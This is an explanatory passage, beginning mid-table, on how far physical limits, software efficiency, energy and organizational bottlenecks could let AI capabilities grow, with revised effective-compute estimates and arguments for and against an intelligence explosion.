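| Observable universe to date | 10^120 in total | 10^90 | Only rules things out |

The brain's operations are arithmetic operations, each of which could take up to about a thousand of the simple logical operations in the lower rows. Conventional computers can approach but not reach the figure in the second row, which reversible computers could exceed. No known technology leads toward the figures in the last three rows.

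Those rows are still useful because they show that some problems are too large to solve by trying every possibility. Bremermann gave the example of a mosaic of 100 by 100 black or white tiles. It has about 10^3010 possible patterns, while a computer with the mass of the Earth could process only about 10^75 bits per second. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 10^390 possible sequences. Even if each test took only one operation, the whole universe could not have tested them all by now. A superintelligence looking for the best protein would have to rule out nearly all of them without testing them.

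But a limit on one method doesn't apply to every method. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) compares ways of finding the secret key used to encrypt a message. An ordinary computer that tries every 256-bit key, erasing one bit each time at room temperature, would need at least 3 × 10^56 joules, the energy in the mass of nearly two billion Suns. A quantum computer could search in about the square root of the number of steps, and Landauer's limit and the Margolus–Levitin bound together set its minimum energy at less than a trillionth of a joule.

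## From physical limits to thinking ability: one estimate of the total room

A better algorithm can save more computation than any hardware could perform, so an estimate of how far AI could improve has to include software. Forethought's 2025 note on physical limits measured software and hardware together as effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. Halving the number of operations needed for a task counts the same as doubling the hardware.

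Forethought estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, and that better chips could add about 6 by approaching Landauer's limit. Making and powering more chips could add about 5 with the energy available on Earth, or 14 with all the Sun's light. These improvements multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to about 23 with Earth's energy or 32 with the Sun's.

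The energy figures are the most secure, since astronomers know the Sun's output precisely. In 2025 AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures, which together give a factor of 300,000. The software figure depends on a guess about a model that didn't exist yet and a judgment about how much better a machine could learn than people do.

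### Rebuilding the software figure

Forethought estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, the same as Cotra's figure for a person of 32. It estimated that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take 10^29, assuming the jump in training compute from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would match the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a training operation were as useful as an operation in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, and software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

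Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain is probably not the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains also have to meet biological constraints, and people can coordinate only through language. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

OpenAI has since released models called GPT-6, but AI companies usually keep their training computation secret. As an exception, Kaplan gave a ceiling of 10^26 operations for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Using 10^26 instead of 10^29 shrinks the gap between AI and human learning from five orders of magnitude to two, and lowers the total for software to between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude.

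| Improvements included | Forethought's estimate (orders of magnitude) | With 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 9 |
| Software and chips | 18 | 15 |
| Software, chips and energy on Earth | 23 | 20 |
| Software, chips and all sunlight | 32 | 29 |

The revision assumes that a model trained with 10^26 operations has learned about as much as an adult. This is hard to judge, because these models cover far more subjects than any one person but are less reliable at some ordinary work. If a model has learned as much as ten people, the gap is one order of magnitude instead of two.

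The ceiling doesn't cover every model, either. backslashN quotes Kaplan's remark that many models used considerably less compute, which would narrow the gap further. A commenter there supposes 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5.0, which would widen it by half an order of magnitude. The uncertainty about the brain is larger. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts a lifetime of learning at 10^22 to 10^26 operations, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to four orders of magnitude.

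Progress can explain only part of the drop from 12 to 9 orders of magnitude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, software improved by about 1.4 orders of magnitude between March 2025 and December 2026. The rest of the drop is probably because the guess of 10^29 was too high.

The revision doesn't change the 4 to 10 orders beyond the brain, which have the least evidence behind them. At the top of that range, a machine could learn what a person learns in 32 years with 10^14 operations, which one Rubin chip performs in six milliseconds. Nothing known rules this out, although it sounds absurd. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second, a person takes in about 10^10 bits by that age, so the machine would have 10,000 operations for each bit, compared with about 10^14 for a brain. Nobody has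 shown that learning needs as many as a brain uses, or that 10,000 would be enough.

### All the light of the Sun

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would allow that much power to erase about 10^47 bits per second. Forethought assumes ten erasures per arithmetic operation, which gives about 10^46 operations per second.

If each human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, all living human brains together perform roughly 8 × 10^24. The solar computer would perform more than 10^21 times as many. In about eight trillionths of a second, it could perform as many operations as all the thinking people have ever done, and in eight microseconds it could match Cotra's total for evolution.

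Forethought's estimate of 14 orders of magnitude is too low for this case. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, of which AI used between 3.5 and 10 gigawatts in 2025. The Sun's output is about 17 orders of magnitude larger than AI's share. The estimate is lower partly because Forethought gives AI only 10 to 30% of the electricity and partly because it rounds down.

The computer would also have to get rid of its heat. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square meter, so a shell that radiates the Sun's whole output at that temperature would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, beyond the orbit of Mars. Light takes almost half an hour to cross such a shell. A computer that ran at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits, but radiated heat is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so the shell would need 10,000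 times the area.

With delays of half an hour, the solar computer would work more like an enormous number of separate minds than like one fast mind. Like Lloyd's one-liter computer, it would suit only problems that split into independent parts.

### What more operations can buy

For some problems, even a huge increase in computation makes little difference. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform more than 10^35 times as many operations per second as a brain. A brute-force search tries every possibility in turn, and each additional bit in the answer doubles the number of possibilities. Since 10^35 is about 2^116, a computer 10^35 times faster could find an answer only about 116 bits longer in the same time.

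In protein design, 116 bits would allow 27 more amino acids. In chess, where a player has about 35 legal moves on average, a program that examined every line of play could look about 23 moves further ahead, counting both players' moves.

Extra computation also extends forecasts of chaotic systems only slightly, because small errors in them grow exponentially. An error that starts at size δ and doubles every T days takes T × log₂(Δ/δ) days to reach Δ, the size that ruins the forecast. Halving the starting error therefore extends the forecast by only T days.

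Weather models divide the atmosphere into cells. Halving the width of the cells takes about 16 times as much computing, because there are eight times as many cells and the time steps must be half as long. With 10^35 times as much computing, a model could halve the width 29 times, shrinking cells from 10 kilometers wide to about a fiftieth of a millimeter. If each halving also halved the error, and errors doubled every two days, forecasts would reach 58 days further. This overestimates the gain, because errors in small eddies double much faster, and the forecast would need starting measurements of the air in every cell.

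But a designer doesn't always need to predict a system to control it. A pilot can't forecast each gust but can correct for it, and a farmer with a greenhouse needs to know less about next month's frost.

Better methods can also remove the need for brute force. In a city laid out as a grid of 30 by 30 blocks, there are about 1.2 × 10^17 routes from one corner to the opposite corner if you travel only east or north. The quickest way to any junction must come through its neighbor to the west or south, so a program can find the quickest route by working outward from the start and keeping only the better option at each junction, which takes 900 comparisons. This improvement is equivalent to 14 orders of magnitude more hardware, the same as Forethought's estimate for using all the Sun's energy.

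Nobody knows how many problems in science have shortcuts like this. Human evolution suggests that a modest increase in computing can sometimes matter a great deal. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, a difference of half an order of magnitude, but only humans have developed technology like the radio telescope.

Some of that difference comes from culture rather than the brain itself, since a person who grew up alone couldn't build a radio telescope either. Size can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have more neurons than people. The comparison also covers only one step in brain evolution, and the next threefold increase might add less ability.

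Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as proposing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, 20 orders of magnitude more resources would bring only 20 equal steps in intelligence. Altman adds that the economic value of such steps grows faster than exponentially.

*Notes from the Circus* objects that equal steps make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale, which nobody has established. Even without such a scale, we can compare performance on particular tasks, for example by counting how many experiments a researcher needs to find a better algorithm.

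### How quickly software is improving

If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, AI would use up the revised 6 to 12 orders of magnitude in 8 to 15 years. Kaplan writes that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much. Kaplan, also a co-founder, and McCandlish both say compute remains important for AI research.

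Many of these gains are hard to trace to a particular invention. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on a web forum, credits a newer training method called Muon with roughly a twofold saving. But it also reports that Gopher, a language model from 2021, matched two families of 2023 models on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the computing, and Gopher's published description doesn't clearly explain why. "Software" in Forethought's sense therefore includes choices about data and training that outsiders can't easily see or copy.

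In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct record of progress. It gives models' log-perplexity in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts each next piece of text on average, so lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

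Cotra, now at the evaluation group METR, helped analyze the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They report that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of ordinary research may have reached its models at once. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

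Better prediction of text doesn't always mean greater ability, either. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a log-perplexity of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than both, at 0.876, but scored 137, lower than o1. Kaplan published this comparison, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Unlike the other two models, o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

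Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* shows the effect across the industry. The best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the acceleration roughly coincides with when reasoning models arrived.

These models also change what extra hardware is good for, because they can spend more computing on a hard question. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving when they use more computing per task than they ever did in training. A company can therefore raise a finished model's performance without retraining it, at least up to a point.

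Pretraining has a limit that doesn't come from physics. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it can't be predicted from what came before. OpenAI doesn't know how close to perfect a model can get. It expects prediction to improve by smaller amounts as models approach the limit, but expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

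Some writers expect AI that improves AI to gain intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that they haven't justified this claim and gives five reasons for doubt: the claim is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow or stop all progress, resources and physical laws impose limits, and ability grows more slowly than computing power.

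Fast growth often stops. A model published in 1960 fitted past growth in the world's population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Research also tends to slow down, because people make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one.

Machines would face harder problems too, but they could also supply more research. Tom Davidson of Forethought expresses this as a ratio, r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Even with diminishing returns, progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better software supplies enough extra AI researchers to more than offset the increasing difficulty, but it slows if r is below 1.

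Estimates of r may be too high, because some algorithms save more computing in larger training runs, and companies would have to use roughly the same chips throughout an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one year's improvements save a factor of 3 on the newer, larger run but 2.5 on a run of the old size. Davidson thinks the effect on r is small and asks companies to publish data that would test this. The same problem affects Forethought's totals, since software gains that depend on more hardware can't be had without it.

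Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is partly arithmetic. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the part that is hard to speed up may be the computing needed for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, a thousand times as much labor with the same chips would speed up progress only about 45-fold.

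METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share at less than half, after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers.

A better researcher can get more from each experiment, however. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had AI models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed program ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. AI models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the improvement continues and extends to larger projects, a shortage of computing will slow research less than the model with fixed exponents predicts.

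Thorstad's final reason, the most relevant to how far computing can take AI, is that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

But whether linear growth is slow depends on the scale. In the Elo system used to rate chess and Go players, a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead scores about a hundred times as much. A steady rise in rating therefore raises the odds of winning exponentially. Similarly, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by less than a quarter between GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and the model that began to solve open problems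 in mathematics.

Thorstad doesn't claim that very intelligent machines are physically impossible. Most of the argument concerns how quickly AI could improve, and AI that improved slowly could still eventually far exceed human ability.

### Ideas that need building

Even a brilliant design has to be built or tested in a factory or laboratory. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) considers it plausible that automated research would make AI much better very quickly. It questions the next step, from better AI to technologies such as molecular machines or a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but very few have estimated how hard such technologies would be to develop.

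This could take a long time, partly because physical experiments can be slow. Testing whether a material lasts ten years can take years unless researchers find a reliable way to speed up its aging.

Calculation can replace some of this work. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. The example supports both sides, because the calculation was right and the engineering still took decades.

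Epoch AI found only one public study that estimates a technology's growth under explicit assumptions about advanced AI. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labor could build, and found that the system could double in weeks. Increasing AI's power use from its 2025 level to the Sun's whole output would take about 56 doublings. That would take less than five years at one doubling a month, or more than a century at one every two years. The faster figure assumes that robots could keep up the pace in space with materials from other planets or asteroids, although Binder's design doesn't cover collecting sunlight throughout the solar system.

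### People and organizations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

Evidence from inside AI companies gives them some support. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Real tasks were messier than benchmarks, which favor tasks that a program can grade. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

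TasteVal is a partial counterexample, because its tasks were open-ended and the models improved quickly. But its designers could score each attempt, which is often impossible for a new theory or a company's strategy.

AI developers can also use new models before other organizations adopt them. A hospital may need years to change its procedures, while an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI may automate AI research, though they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. Their objection applies more strongly to Forethought's hardware estimates than to its software estimate, because more hardware requires chip factories, power stations and building permits, which depend on many organizations outside the AI companies.
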